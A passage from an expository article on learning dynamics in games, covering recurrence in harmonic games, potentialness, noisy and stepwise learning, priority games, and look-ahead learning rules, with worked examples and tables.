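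for every combination x of mixed strategies. Each bracket compares what player i earns now with what they would earn by switching to qᵢ. If some players are doing better than they would at qᵢ, others must be doing worse, and the weighted differences cancel exactly. Here q is the Nash equilibrium that the μ weights define, and Legacci and colleagues call it, together with the weights mᵢ, the strategic centre of the game.

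A game can have a fully mixed equilibrium without being harmonic. The matching game has one at p = q = 1/2, but at p = q = 0.7 each player earns 0.16 and would earn 0 by switching to 1/2. Both brackets are therefore positive, and no positive weights can make them cancel.

The same authors give an example in which an army decides whether to attack a fortress and the fortress decides whether to activate its defences. The payoffs are as follows, with the army's first.

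| | Fortress: Defend | Fortress: Stand down |
|---|---|---|
| **Army: Attack** | −3, 1 | 2, −4 |
| **Army: Hold back** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

This game isn't zero-sum, but it is harmonic if Attack has weight 1, Hold back 5, Defend 2 and Stand down 3. At its centre, the army attacks with probability 1/6 and the fortress defends with probability 2/5. The weights mᵢ are 6 for the army and 5 for the fortress. Suppose the army attacks with probability 1/2 and the fortress defends with probability 3/5. The army earns −1/2, which is 1/3 less than the −1/6 it would earn if it alone switched to its centre probability. The fortress earns −0.8, which is 0.4 more than the −1.2 it would earn if it alone switched. Multiplied by the weights, these differences are 6 × (−1/3) = −2 and 5 × 0.4 = 2, which sum to zero.

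The unweighted split gives this game a harmonic share of only 78%, but learning still cycles as it does in Matching Pennies, because the recurrence theorem requires only that suitable weights exist.

### Why trajectories return

The proof of recurrence combines two facts about FTRL. The first concerns the players' scores, the accumulated payoffs y(a) from which they compute their strategies. If we follow every point in a small block of possible scores as the players learn, the block can change shape but its volume stays the same. This is because the payoff of each of player i's actions depends on the other players' strategies, and so on their scores, but not on player i's own scores. The rate at which each score changes therefore does not depend on its own value.

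Constant volume does not by itself prevent convergence, because volume stays constant in every game, including games where strategies converge. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the score of Defect minus the score of Cooperate grows at rate 1 for both players from any starting point. A set of starting scores therefore moves towards infinity without changing volume, while the corresponding strategies all converge to defection.

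Harmonic games have a second property that stops the scores from drifting apart like this. For exponential weights, it is that the following product stays constant:

G(x) = Πᵢ Πₐ xᵢ(a)^μᵢ(a)

To check this, take the logarithm and differentiate. Each ln xᵢ(a) changes at rate vᵢ(a) − v̄ᵢ under the replicator dynamics, so

d(ln G)/dt = Σᵢ Σₐ μᵢ(a) [vᵢ(a) − v̄ᵢ] = Σᵢ mᵢ [uᵢ(qᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)] = 0

The last step is the balance condition with its sign reversed. In Matching Pennies, the product is p(1 − p)q(1 − q). It equals 0.0525 both at p = 0.5, q = 0.7 and at p = 0.7, q = 0.5, which are two points on the same loop.

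Every factor in the product is at most 1, so none can approach zero while the product stays constant. Each action's probability therefore stays above some positive minimum, and the gap between any two actions' scores stays bounded. In the siege game, the constant product is a(1 − a)⁵d²(1 − d)³, where a is the probability that the army attacks and d the probability that the fortress defends. If a starts at 50% and d at 40%, then over each loop a ranges from 1.7% to 50% and d from 11% to 76%.

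The score differences therefore stay within a bounded region, and their motion preserves volume, so Henri Poincaré's recurrence theorem applies. Take any small set A of starting points, and let N be the points of A that never return to A at any whole-numbered time. If N's positions at times 3 and 8 overlapped, running both back three units would show that some point of N had returned to N after five units, which contradicts the definition of N. The same argument works for any two times, so the positions of N never overlap. They all have the same volume, and infinitely many of them fit into a region of finite volume, so that volume must be zero. Almost every point of A therefore returns to A, and the same reasoning applies to every later return and to arbitrarily small sets. Strategies depend continuously on score differences, so they return too.

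Legacci and colleagues note that the trajectories form closed loops in the smallest games: two players with two actions each, two players with two and three actions, and three players with two actions each. In larger games, the theorem gives no useful estimate of how long a return takes. If A spans a tenth of the region's width in each of 20 dimensions, the volume argument guarantees only that some point of A returns within about 10²⁰ units of time. A training run in a large harmonic game could end long before play returned close to its starting point.

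### From the replicator dynamics to all of FTRL

Researchers had already proved recurrence for two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium and for some network versions of those games. In *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (2024), Legacci and colleagues extended the result to harmonic games. Their proof applies to the replicator dynamics and uses the original, unweighted definition of a harmonic game.

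They measured volume in the space of strategies using the Shahshahani metric, and called a game incompressible if the replicator dynamics preserve this volume. They proved that a finite game is incompressible exactly when it is harmonic. This was surprising because harmonic games are defined by adding up gains on a graph, while incompressibility is defined by the geometry of a learning rule. The strategy space also has finite total volume under this metric, so Poincaré's theorem applies to harmonic games.

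With two players and two actions each, the difference between a potential game and a harmonic one is easy to calculate. In the matching game, a small patch of starting points changes volume at the rate −2(2p − 1)(2q − 1), with each player contributing half. At p = q = 0.7 the patch shrinks at a rate of 32% per unit of time, which is consistent with many starting points leading to the same equilibrium. The patch expands where the players tend to mismatch. In Matching Pennies, player 2's contribution has the opposite sign and cancels player 1's everywhere, so no region can draw trajectories together.

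The equivalence between harmonic and incompressible games holds for the replicator dynamics but not for other FTRL rules, so Legacci and colleagues left recurrence under the other rules as a conjecture. In December 2024, joined by Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras, they proved it in *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games*. Their theorem covers all FTRL rules in continuous time and all harmonic games with μ weights. The proof is the one above, with the product G replaced by a more general quantity, a weighted sum of the players' distances from the strategic centre, where each player's penalty function h determines how to measure distance. They also proved that this sum stays constant only if the game is harmonic with that centre.

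The theorem does not directly cover games whose γ factors must vary with the other players' actions. Rescaling the payoffs by those factors produces a game that the theorem does cover, with the same profitable pure moves. But the rescaling can change how fast each player learns in different situations, so the two games' trajectories may differ.

### What recurrence means for progress and regret

*Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) proves that if the dynamics are recurrent, any continuous function of the players' strategies that never decreases along a trajectory must stay constant along it. If the function rose, it would have to lose that gain when play returned near its starting point. *What preferences can* notes that, for the same reason, harmonic games have no attractor smaller than the whole strategy space. A developer tracking a single score for the joint system could therefore see it improve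 for a while, but not indefinitely, even though each agent always moved in the direction that raised its own payoff.

Regret stays low all the same. Dividing the replicator equation by x(a) and integrating from the start to time T gives

ln x(a, T) − ln x(a, 0) = ∫ [v(a) − v̄] dt

The right side is the player's regret for not having played a throughout. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so this regret cannot exceed −ln x(a, 0). If the player starts with equal probabilities, this bound is the logarithm of the number of actions, as mentioned earlier. For FTRL in general, the bound is the difference between the highest and lowest values of the penalty h. These bounds hold in every game.

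By the same formula, players who circle can have less regret than players who settle. In Matching Pennies from p = 0.5, q = 0.7, player 1's regret never exceeds ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 and returns to zero twice per loop, each time p passes through 0.5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who starts at p = 0.5 and learns to defect has regret that rises toward ln 2 = 0.69 and never falls. Despite the low regret in cycles, Legacci and colleagues consider it debatable whether players whose strategies keep returning to the start have learned anything.

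### Finite steps in Matching Pennies

Exact recurrence depends on continuous time. A short calculation explains the outward drift of stepwise FTRL in Matching Pennies, mentioned earlier. With the quadratic penalty h(p) = p²/2 for player 1, and the same for player 2, FTRL in discrete steps has a simple form as long as both probabilities stay between 0 and 1:

p′ = p + η(4q − 2)

q′ = q + η(2 − 4p)

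Here p′ and q′ are the new probabilities and η is the learning rate. Measure both from the equilibrium by writing a = p − 1/2 and b = q − 1/2. Then a′ = a + 4ηb and b′ = b − 4ηa, and squaring and adding gives

a′² + b′² = a² + 8ηab + 16η²b² + b² − 8ηab + 16η²a² = (1 + 16η²)(a² + b²)

Each step is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current point. In continuous time, this motion follows a circle around the equilibrium. A straight step of any length follows the tangent and lands outside the circle.

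At η = 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 16% per step and doubles in about five steps. Play that starts 0.01 from equilibrium circles it about three times and reaches the boundary after roughly 53 steps. There it enters the endless cycle of best responses.

A lower learning rate delays this outcome but does not prevent it. At η = 0.001, the squared distance takes about 43,000 steps to double. By then the players have made about 90 times as much learning progress, measured by η times the number of steps, as they make before it doubles at η = 0.1.

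The same drift affects every FTRL rule in every harmonic game if all players use the same learning rate. In continuous time, the players' scores move along a contour of a convex, bowl-shaped function. Each discrete step instead follows a straight line tangent to the contour, which can never end lower in the bowl, so by this measure stepwise FTRL never gets closer to the strategic centre. Rules that add a look-ahead step to each update can reverse the drift.

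In a potential game, one step of size η raises the potential by an amount proportional to η, while the error from moving in a straight line is proportional to η². If η is small enough, the progress outweighs the error. In a harmonic game, the term proportional to η is exactly zero, so the error determines the direction however small η is.

### Noise in the payoffs

Real agents usually estimate payoffs from samples, so their scores contain random errors. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) models these errors by adding continuous random shocks to the scores in FTRL. The shocks average to zero, may be correlated between actions and players, and do not shrink over time.

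In harmonic games, such noise pushes play outwards for the same reason as finite steps do. On an upward-curving bowl, a random push to one side raises a point by more than the opposite push lowers it, so shocks with an average of zero still raise it on average. In Matching Pennies under exponential weights, suppose independent shocks with variance σ² per unit of time disturb each player's score lead of Heads over Tails. The negative logarithm of the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q), which would otherwise stay constant, then rises on average at the rate

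σ² [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]

This rate is σ²/2 at the equilibrium and falls towards zero near the corners, where both players almost always choose the same action.

Cauvin and colleagues proved that in every harmonic game, the expected value of the corresponding quantity grows without limit, however weak the noise, as long as the noise affects the scores in every direction. On average, play takes a finite time to leave any region that excludes the boundary, but the average time until it returns is infinite.

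An individual run can still return to the interior after a finite time, so it does not necessarily converge to the boundary. A random walk can similarly return to its starting point even though the average wait is infinite. Play also does not settle on a smaller set of actions, because no such set is stable in a harmonic game when the penalty stays bounded, as the entropic one does. Agents in a noisy harmonic game are therefore likely to spend long periods close to pure strategies and switch between them at random.

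In any game, every player comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy in finite time, and keeps doing so. If play converges to a point, that point must be a pure Nash equilibrium, so play never settles in a game without one. One example is Entry Deterrence, a game in which a firm decides whether to enter a market and the incumbent decides whether to fight. Without noise, about half of the starting points lead to states that are not pure, but with any noise, play cannot converge to those states.

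The time bounds are finite but weak. For exponential weights, the bound on the average time for a player to come within ε of a pure strategy grows exponentially in 1/ε². It shows that the player will eventually get that close, but is little help in predicting whether this will happen during a training run of realistic length.

Noise disrupts learning much less in potential games that have strict equilibria, as most do. Strict equilibria remain stable under noisy FTRL, and play that starts close enough to one converges to it with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Noise may still affect which equilibrium the players reach if they start near the boundary between two of them.

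These conclusions depend on noise entering through the scores. Older models apply random shocks to the growth of biological populations or to the way individuals imitate one another. Both kinds of model reduce to the replicator dynamics without noise, but behave differently from FTRL when noise is added. Cauvin and colleagues point out that strong enough noise in the imitation model makes every pure combination of actions stable, even those that are not equilibria.

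## What happens in games that contain both parts?

Most games contain both a potential part and a harmonic part, and learning in them can settle or cycle. In random games, a larger potential part makes settling more likely. But whether the game has a strict equilibrium often matters more than the proportions of the two parts.

The proofs for purely potential and purely harmonic games do not carry over to mixtures, because the harmonic part can push play down the potential, and the potential part can change the product that stays constant in a harmonic game. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) notes that the analyses of potential and harmonic games differ drastically, even though some learning rules converge in both. Most of what researchers know about mixtures comes from experiments and theorems about special cases.

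### Potentialness

Potentialness compares the sizes of the two parts:

potentialness = ‖potential part‖ / (‖potential part‖ + ‖harmonic part‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of a part's squared size. A harmonic game has potentialness 0 and a potential game has potentialness 1.

The harmonic share uses squared sizes, so it and potentialness do not generally add up to one. If the harmonic share is s, potentialness is √(1 − s) / (√(1 − s) + √s). Both equal 1/2 when the parts are the same size, but a harmonic share of 1/5 corresponds to a potentialness of 2/3, not 4/5.

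Like the unweighted harmonic share, potentialness depends on the units of each player's payoffs. Doubling player 1's payoffs in Matching Pennies raises potentialness from 0 to 0.25.

### Experiments on random games

In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Martin Bichler and four co-authors tested whether potentialness predicts convergence. For each combination of player count and action count, they generated a million games, drawing every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They sorted the games into 20 bands by potentialness and ran entropic mirror descent, a stepwise form of exponential weights, starting with every action equally likely.

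A run counted as converged if, within 2,000 steps, every player's payoff came within one part in 100 million of what its best reply would have earned. The learning rate started at 8 and fell only to about 5.5, so the steps were large. At a rate of 8, if one action's payoff is 0.5 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 55 in a single step. The paper reports similar results with smaller steps.

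Games with potentialness below 0.4 rarely converged, while those above 0.6 mostly did, according to *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*. These thresholds correspond to harmonic shares of about 69% and 31%.

Potentialness fell as the number of players or actions grew, and it varied less from game to game. The probability that a random game has a strict equilibrium also falls with size, but it levels off at 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. For example, with ten players and two actions each, the harmonic share averages 80%, which corresponds to a potentialness of about one third, yet well over half of such games have a strict equilibrium.

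The same authors calculated potentialness for some standard games:

| Game | Potentialness | Pure equilibrium? | Did mirror descent converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 0.00 | No | No |
| Jordan's variants of Matching Pennies | 0.00 to 0.50 | No | No |
| Shapley's game | 0.36 | No | No |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.94 | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |

In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The game's potentialness depends on the payoffs. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) uses a version in which the players earn 3 and 2 if they coordinate on one outcome, 2 and 3 if they coordinate on the other, and nothing otherwise. The gains around the loop add up to zero, so this version is an exact potential game with potentialness 1.

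The potentialness of Shapley's game is even less stable. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which the winner earns 2, the loser earns 1, and each earns 0 in a tie. This version has a potentialness of 0.63, above the level at which most random games converged, but it has no pure equilibrium and fictitious play generally cycles in it.

### A family with one adjustable proportion

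A simple family of games shows how behaviour can change abruptly while potentialness changes smoothly. Take a times a matching game, in which both players earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, and add b times Matching Pennies, with a and b positive. The payoffs are:

| | Player 2: Heads | Player 2: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Heads** | a + b, a − b | −b, b |
| **Player 1: Tails** | −b, b | a + b, a − b |

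Starting from Heads–Heads with a switch by player 2, the gains around the loop are 2b − a, 2b + a, 2b − a and 2b + a. Their average is 2b, which is the harmonic part on each edge. The potential part is −a, a, −a, a. The sizes are therefore 4b and 2a, and potentialness is

2a / (2a + 4b) = a / (a + 2b)

Player 1 always wants to match. Player 2 gains a − 2b by matching, so it wants to match only when a is greater than 2b, or equivalently, when potentialness exceeds 1/2. In that case, Heads–Heads and Tails–Tails are both strict equilibria, and the replicator dynamics settle at one of them from almost every starting point.

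If a is less than 2b, player 2 wants to mismatch and no pure equilibrium exists. With p and q as the probabilities of Heads, the replicator dynamics are:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2b + a)(2q − 1)

dq/dt = −q(1 − q)(2b − a)(2p − 1)

Along every trajectory, the quantity

[p(1 − p)]^(2b − a) · [q(1 − q)]^(2b + a)

stays constant, because the changes in its two factors cancel. The orbits are closed loops, just as in ordinary Matching Pennies, even though the potential part is not zero.

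This happens because both players are still playing Matching Pennies, but for different stakes. Player 1's gains are (2b + a)/(2b − a) times as large as player 2's. Multiplying player 1's payoffs by (2b − a)/(2b + a) makes the stakes equal and the game purely harmonic. In this range, the potential part comes only from the difference in stakes.

In the table, b = 1 and a varies. The last column gives the time per loop, 4π/√(4b² − a²), for small loops around the mixed equilibrium.

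| a | Potentialness | Player 2's gain from matching | Long-run play | Time per loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −2 | Closed loops | 6.3 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −1 | Closed loops | 7.3 |
| 1.9 | 0.49 | −0.1 | Closed loops | 20.1 |
| 2.1 | 0.51 | 0.1 | Settles on a match | – |
| 4 | 0.67 | 2 | Settles on a match | – |

The loops slow down as potentialness approaches 1/2 from below, so a short run may seem to have settled. At exactly 1/2, player 2 is indifferent and never moves, while player 1 moves towards its best reply.

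With finite steps, play below 1/2 spirals outwards. Under FTRL with the quadratic penalty, each step multiplies the weighted squared distance (2b − a)(p − 1/2)² + (2b + a)(q − 1/2)² by 1 + 4η²(4b² − a²), as long as play stays away from the boundary. At a = 1.9 and b = 1, this distance grows about a tenth as fast as in Matching Pennies, but keeps growing. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* that plain FTRL moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate in every harmonic game whose payoffs are sums of pairwise interactions between players.

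### What potentialness adds to a direct check

In other games with two players and two actions each, the change can happen at values other than 1/2. If the harmonic part is h > 0 on each edge, its size is 2h. A strict equilibrium requires a negative label on some edge of the loop, so the potential part must be below −h there. The smallest potential part that reaches −h is −h on one edge and h/3 on the other three. This gives a potentialness of 0.366, so no game below that value has a strict equilibrium.

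The largest potential part that creates no negative label is −h on three edges and 3h on the fourth, which corresponds to 0.634. Above 0.634, the game always has a strict equilibrium unless some labels are exactly zero.

Between these limits, a game that cycles can have higher potentialness than one that settles. If the gains around the loop are 1, 1, 1 and 17, potentialness is 0.58, but the replicator dynamics cycle because every switch in that direction benefits the player who makes it. If the gains are −1, 7, 7 and 7, potentialness is only 0.41, but play settles because one player has a dominant action.

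In two-by-two games without ties, almost every trajectory of the replicator dynamics therefore settles if the game has a strict equilibrium, and play cycles if it does not. Once an analyst knows whether a strict equilibrium exists, knowing the game's potentialness does not improve the prediction.

Potentialness can add information in larger games, where a strict equilibrium may attract only some starting points. The convergence plot in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* covers only games with at least one strict equilibrium, and the fraction of runs that converge still rises with potentialness. The same pattern appeared when each game started from 25 random points instead of the uniform strategy. However, games with similar potentialness differed widely in how often they converged, so potentialness is a better guide to the average across many games than to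 any particular game.

Checking for a strict equilibrium is also easier than calculating potentialness. A game with four players and seven actions each has 2,401 action combinations and 28,812 edges, and one pass over the labels finds every strict equilibrium. The paper's method for calculating potentialness uses a matrix with about 830 million entries, although the same matrix can be reused for all games of that size. In experiments that varied the proportions of the potential and harmonic parts in auctions and contests, learning began to converge when a strict equilibrium appeared.

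### Priority games and improving moves

A game can have a substantial harmonic part without making agents cycle. One example is priority games, in which agents announce levels to decide who goes first. Lin and colleagues proved that the harmonic part of these games is never zero if at least two agents conflict and each place lost in the order lowers an agent's payoff by the same amount. Yet if agents move one at a time and only when they strictly gain, they always stop eventually.

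This holds because raising an agent's level can never put it behind someone it was ahead of, so lowering its level can never bring a strict gain. Every improving move therefore raises the sum of all the levels. With N agents and K levels, this sum can rise at most N(K − 1) times. For example, eight vehicles with three levels each can make at most 16 improving moves.

If ties follow a fixed ranking of the agents, all the pure equilibria also produce the same order of service. In every conflict, the agent that the tie rule favours goes first. The harmonic part changes how much agents gain from improving moves but does not reverse the direction of any of those moves. However, if agents also switch between equally good levels, they can go around the loop forever, because the last two moves in the smallest priority game leave the moving agent's payoff unchanged.

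A tiny penalty for choosing a high level can make those free moves profitable. Suppose that in the smallest priority game the penalty is c, where c is between 0 and 1. The gains around the loop become 1 − c, 1 − c, c and c. When both levels are high, agent 1 gains c by lowering its level, since it has to wait either way. Agent 0 then gains c by lowering its level too, because it still wins the tie. Agent 1 can then gain 1 − c by raising its level again, which restarts the loop.

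At a price of c = 0.01, potentialness falls only from 0.500 to 0.495, but agents now never run out of improving moves. Lin and colleagues proved that such a price eliminates every pure equilibrium in any priority game of this kind with at least one conflict. The harmonic part does not change, because the price depends only on an agent's own level.

### Circulation under noisy learning

The harmonic part has a clearer effect on agents that respond to the size of their gains and sometimes make mistakes. At each step of log-linear learning, one randomly chosen agent picks a new level x with probability proportional to exp(βu(x)), where u(x) is its payoff from x. The agent chooses uniformly at random if β is zero and almost always picks a best reply if β is large.

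In a potential game, once the process has reached its long-run distribution, the agents make each switch exactly as often as the reverse switch. A harmonic part upsets this balance. When β is small and all agents are equally likely to move, the net flow per step along an edge is approximately

βh / (N·K^(N + 1))

where h is the harmonic part on that edge. In the smallest priority game, h is 1/2 and N and K are both 2, so the net flow is β/32. At β = 0.1, play makes about one net turn around the loop every 320 steps.

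This circulation barely affects the fraction of time that agents spend at each combination of levels, which to first order in β depends only on the potential part. An observer who records only these fractions could therefore mistake the system for a potential game, although the order of the moves would show the circulation.

Lin and colleagues measured the circulation by its entropy production, which reflects how easily an observer could tell a recording of play from the same recording in reverse. They compared four traffic layouts for eight vehicles with three priority levels:

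| Layout | Conflicts | Harmonic share | Potentialness | Entropy production divided by β² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate pairs | 4 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.074 |
| Ring | 8 | 1/3 | 0.59 | 0.148 |
| One vehicle that conflicts with all the others | 7 | 1/5 | 0.67 | 0.130 |
| Crossing without signals | 16 | 1/5 | 0.67 | 0.296 |

Entropy production depends on the total squared size of the harmonic part, not its share, and every conflict contributes the same amount. The layout with the lowest potentialness therefore circulates least. The last two layouts have the same potentialness, but entropy production at the crossing is more than twice as high.

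The formulas apply only to very noisy agents. At the crossing, the formula for entropy production is accurate to about 1% at β = 0.1, but gives more than twice the true value at β = 1. By β = 8, the agents spend about 65% of their time at the pure equilibria.

### A limit on payoff design

Designers often model a system of interacting agents as a potential game, because a single common objective is easier to analyse. The harmonic share is the smallest relative squared error that any such model can have in predicting the agents' gains, with all single-agent moves weighted equally. For the eight-vehicle crossing, every potential-game model has an error of at least one fifth.

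Changing how much each place in the order is worth cannot eliminate this error. Lin and colleagues proved that if all N agents compete with one another, the harmonic share is at least 1/N, whatever each place is worth. Only a payoff that falls by the same amount with each place reaches this minimum. With eight agents, the minimum is 12.5%, which limits potentialness to about 0.73. If the levels are continuous, a penalty that grows with the square of the place raises the harmonic share to 14%, and a payoff that rewards only first place raises it to 35%.

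The theorem assumes that payoffs depend only on an agent's place, that a fixed ranking breaks ties, and that there are at least three priority levels. With two levels and seven agents, one payoff gets very slightly below 1/7. Some networks where not everyone competes also allow small improvements on the equal-steps payoff.

Payments between agents can remove the harmonic part if the payments depend on both agents' levels. In the smallest priority game, such payments would cancel the contest over who goes first and leave only the shared incentive to raise levels. The floor also doesn't measure efficiency, because exactly one agent waits in each conflict whatever levels the agents choose.

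### Guarantees near a potential game

Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo measure the distance between two games by the largest difference δ between their labels on any edge. They first show that two games can be close by this measure and still behave differently. In one pair, changing a single payoff from slightly above zero to slightly below it turns convergence into an endless cycle. Both games have a potentialness of about 0.41, so neither is close to a potential game.

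Suppose players take turns at random and switch only to better actions. If their game has C action combinations and is within δ of a potential game, then after a finite time they reach only combinations where no player can gain more than δC by switching.

To see why, suppose that play keeps returning to a combination from which someone gains α. Play must then follow a loop of at most C improving moves that includes this gain. In the potential game, the gains around that loop add up to zero. Each actual gain differs from the corresponding gain in the potential game by at most δ, so the actual gains add up to at most δC. Since α is one of these gains and none of them is negative, α cannot exceed δC.

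The bound is useful for small games that are very close to potential. In the one-parameter family with a = 1 and b = 0.01, δ is 0.02 and C is 4, so no player can eventually gain more than 0.08. For eight vehicles with three levels, C is 6,561 and δ is at least 1/2 whichever potential game is used for comparison, so the bound is at least 3,280. This gives no information, because no vehicle at the crossing can gain more than 4. However, the separate argument for priority games proves that improving moves end.

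Candogan and colleagues also studied fictitious play, in which all players respond simultaneously to each other's average past play. With N players, after enough rounds, the potential of the average strategies rises whenever some player could gain more than Nδ by switching strategy. The averages therefore keep returning to strategies where no player can gain much more than Nδ. If the game has finitely many equilibria and δ is small enough, the averages end up close to an equilibrium. The Nδ bound grows with the number of players rather than the number of combinations, but it applies to average play, not to the actions players are using at any moment.

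These results do not directly cover no-regret learning. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* notes that the learning rules they apply to can leave players with positive regret, and presents its experiments as initial evidence that no-regret rules also converge near potential games.

A simple argument supports part of that conclusion. Suppose any player who leaves a strict equilibrium loses at least 0.5. If a change to the game alters every label by less than 0.5, the equilibrium remains strict, and FTRL still converges to it from nearby starting points. The argument does not show how close those starting points must be, or what happens from farther away.

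### Fictitious play in zero-sum and potential mixtures

Chen and colleagues found a condition that guarantees that fictitious play converges, without requiring the harmonic part to be small. They considered two-player games that are equivalent to either a zero-sum game or a game with identical payoffs. Two games are equivalent here if one can be turned into the other by multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding nonstrategic payoffs.

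Split such a game into its potential part P and its harmonic part H. Fictitious play then converges in every mixture

λP + (1 − λ)H

for any number λ. The proof shows that every mixture is again equivalent to a zero-sum game or an identical-payoff game, except at isolated values of λ where one player has an action that is best whatever the other does. Fictitious play converges in all these cases. A computer can check the condition quickly from the payoff table.

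In one example with three actions per player, the mixture is equivalent to a zero-sum game when λ is below 5/6 and to an identical-payoff game when λ is above it. Chen and colleagues ran fictitious play for 500,000 rounds at each of many values of λ. As λ rose from 0, the equilibrium that average play approached shifted from playing all three actions equally often to playing only one. This shift ended shortly before 5/6, and the equilibrium did not change at the threshold.

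The condition excludes many mixtures, including Shapley's game. That game is the sum of an identical-payoff game and a zero-sum game. Fictitious play converges in each part separately, but the sum is not equivalent to either type.

Here too, convergence means that the averages converge. The one-parameter family satisfies the condition on both sides of its threshold. When the parameter is below 1/2, fictitious play leads the players to use Heads and Tails equally on average, while their actual choices keep switching between the two.

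## Can changing the learning rule stop the cycling?

In two-player zero-sum games such as Matching Pennies, three changes to the learning rule can lead the players to equilibrium. The players can look one step ahead before each update, add a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy, or use the average of their past strategies instead of the latest one. Looking ahead also works in every harmonic game. The proofs assume that all players follow the rule and know the exact expected payoff of each action. Training with neural networks seldom provides these exact payoffs.

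### Looking ahead

Plain FTRL spirals outwards because each step follows the tangent to a curved path. Extrapolated FTRL, which Legacci and colleagues analysed in *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games*, corrects the direction by splitting each step in two. Each player first makes a tentative move from its current scores y:

ỹ = y + ηg

Here g is a guess at the payoffs of the player's actions. The player then goes back to y and makes the real move, using the payoffs v that its actions would earn against the others' tentative strategies x̃:

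y′ = y + ηv(x̃)

The extra-gradient form calculates g from the players' current strategies, so it needs two payoff calculations per step. The optimistic form reuses the payoffs from the previous tentative strategies, so it needs only one. Its tentative scores change from one step to the next by η times (2 × latest payoffs − previous payoffs), as if the latest change in payoffs were about to repeat.

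Matching Pennies shows how this reverses the spiral. As before, let a = p − 1/2 and b = q − 1/2, use the quadratic penalty, and write k for 4η. A plain step leads to a + kb and b − ka. The extra-gradient form treats that point as tentative and uses its payoffs for the real move:

a′ = a + k(b − ka) = (1 − k²)a + kb

b′ = b − k(a + kb) = (1 − k²)b − ka

Squaring and adding gives

a′² + b′² = (1 − k² + k⁴)(a² + b²)

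The factor is below 1 whenever η is below 1/4. At η = 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium shrinks by 13% per step, whereas under plain FTRL it grows by 16%. For example, a plain step from p = 0.5, q = 0.7 leads to p = 0.58, q = 0.7. Player 2 would benefit from lowering q at that point, so the real move ends at p = 0.58, q = 0.668, which is closer to equilibrium than the start.

In the long run, the optimistic form shrinks the squared distance by 20% per step at the same learning rate, but it converges only at learning rates up to about 0.144.

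Legacci and colleagues proved that both forms converge to the set of Nash equilibria in every harmonic game, from the standard start with all scores at zero, if each player's learning rate satisfies

ηᵢ ≤ mᵢKᵢ / [2(N + 2) maxⱼ mⱼGⱼ]

N is the number of players, and mᵢ is the sum of player i's harmonic weights. Kᵢ measures how sharply the penalty curves and equals 1 for the entropic penalty. Gᵢ is an upper bound on how fast player i's payoffs can change as strategies change. Under this condition, every player's total regret also stays below a constant no matter how long they play.

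For exponential weights in Matching Pennies, the condition allows learning rates up to 1/8, and at that rate the regret bound is about 11. In the siege game described earlier, the limits are 0.05 for the army and 0.042 for the fortress.

The proof tracks the weighted sum of distances from the strategic centre, which stays constant in continuous time. In a harmonic game, the payoffs at the tentative strategies have no first-order effect on this sum. The only other effects are a reduction that depends on the squared lengths of the moves and a possible increase because payoffs change between the tentative and real moves. The limit on the learning rate keeps the increase smaller than the reduction, so the sum keeps falling. Because it cannot fall below zero, the moves must shrink towards zero, which can happen only as play approaches equilibrium.

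### How fast looking ahead works

Legacci and colleagues left the speed of convergence open. In October 2026, Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* that, for a small enough constant learning rate, the distance to equilibrium after t steps is at most a constant times

exp(−γη²t)

where γ > 0 depends on the game. The η² matches the Matching Pennies calculation, in which each step removes a fraction of about 16η². The theorem covers the entropic penalty and several others, under a mild condition that always holds when payoffs are sums of pairwise interactions. It also identifies which equilibrium the players reach from a given start.

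However, γ can be tiny. In *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) analyzed optimistic exponential weights in two-player zero-sum games with a single, fully mixed equilibrium. They proved that the rate depends roughly on exp(−1/δ), where δ is the smallest probability in that equilibrium. This factor is about 0.14 when δ is 0.5 and about 0.00005 when δ is 0.1. When a player almost always chooses the same action, a change in scores barely changes its strategy. The tentative move then leads to nearly the same payoffs as the current position, so the correction almost disappears.

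The same paper builds on an earlier proof that, however many steps training runs for, there is a two-by-two zero-sum game in which the optimistic player's final strategies are still far from equilibrium. But in two-by-two games, at least one of the first T pairs of strategies has an exploitability of order 1/√T or less, ignoring logarithmic factors. A developer would need a way to measure exploitability to find that pair.

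### Adding a penalty and moving the reference

Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, changed the payoffs instead of the update. A player that chooses action a with probability x(a) pays an extra

τ ln(x(a)/r(a))

when it plays a. Here r is a reference strategy and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Each player also receives the opponent's penalty, which keeps the game zero-sum without affecting anyone's incentives.

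In Matching Pennies with a reference of 1/2, the replicator equation for player 1 becomes

d/dt ln(p/(1 − p)) = 4q − 2 − τ ln(p/(1 − p))

The first two terms on the right produce the usual loop, and the last one pulls p towards 1/2. Close to equilibrium, the squared distance shrinks at rate 2τ. Perolat and colleagues proved convergence for all two-player zero-sum games and for networks of such games.

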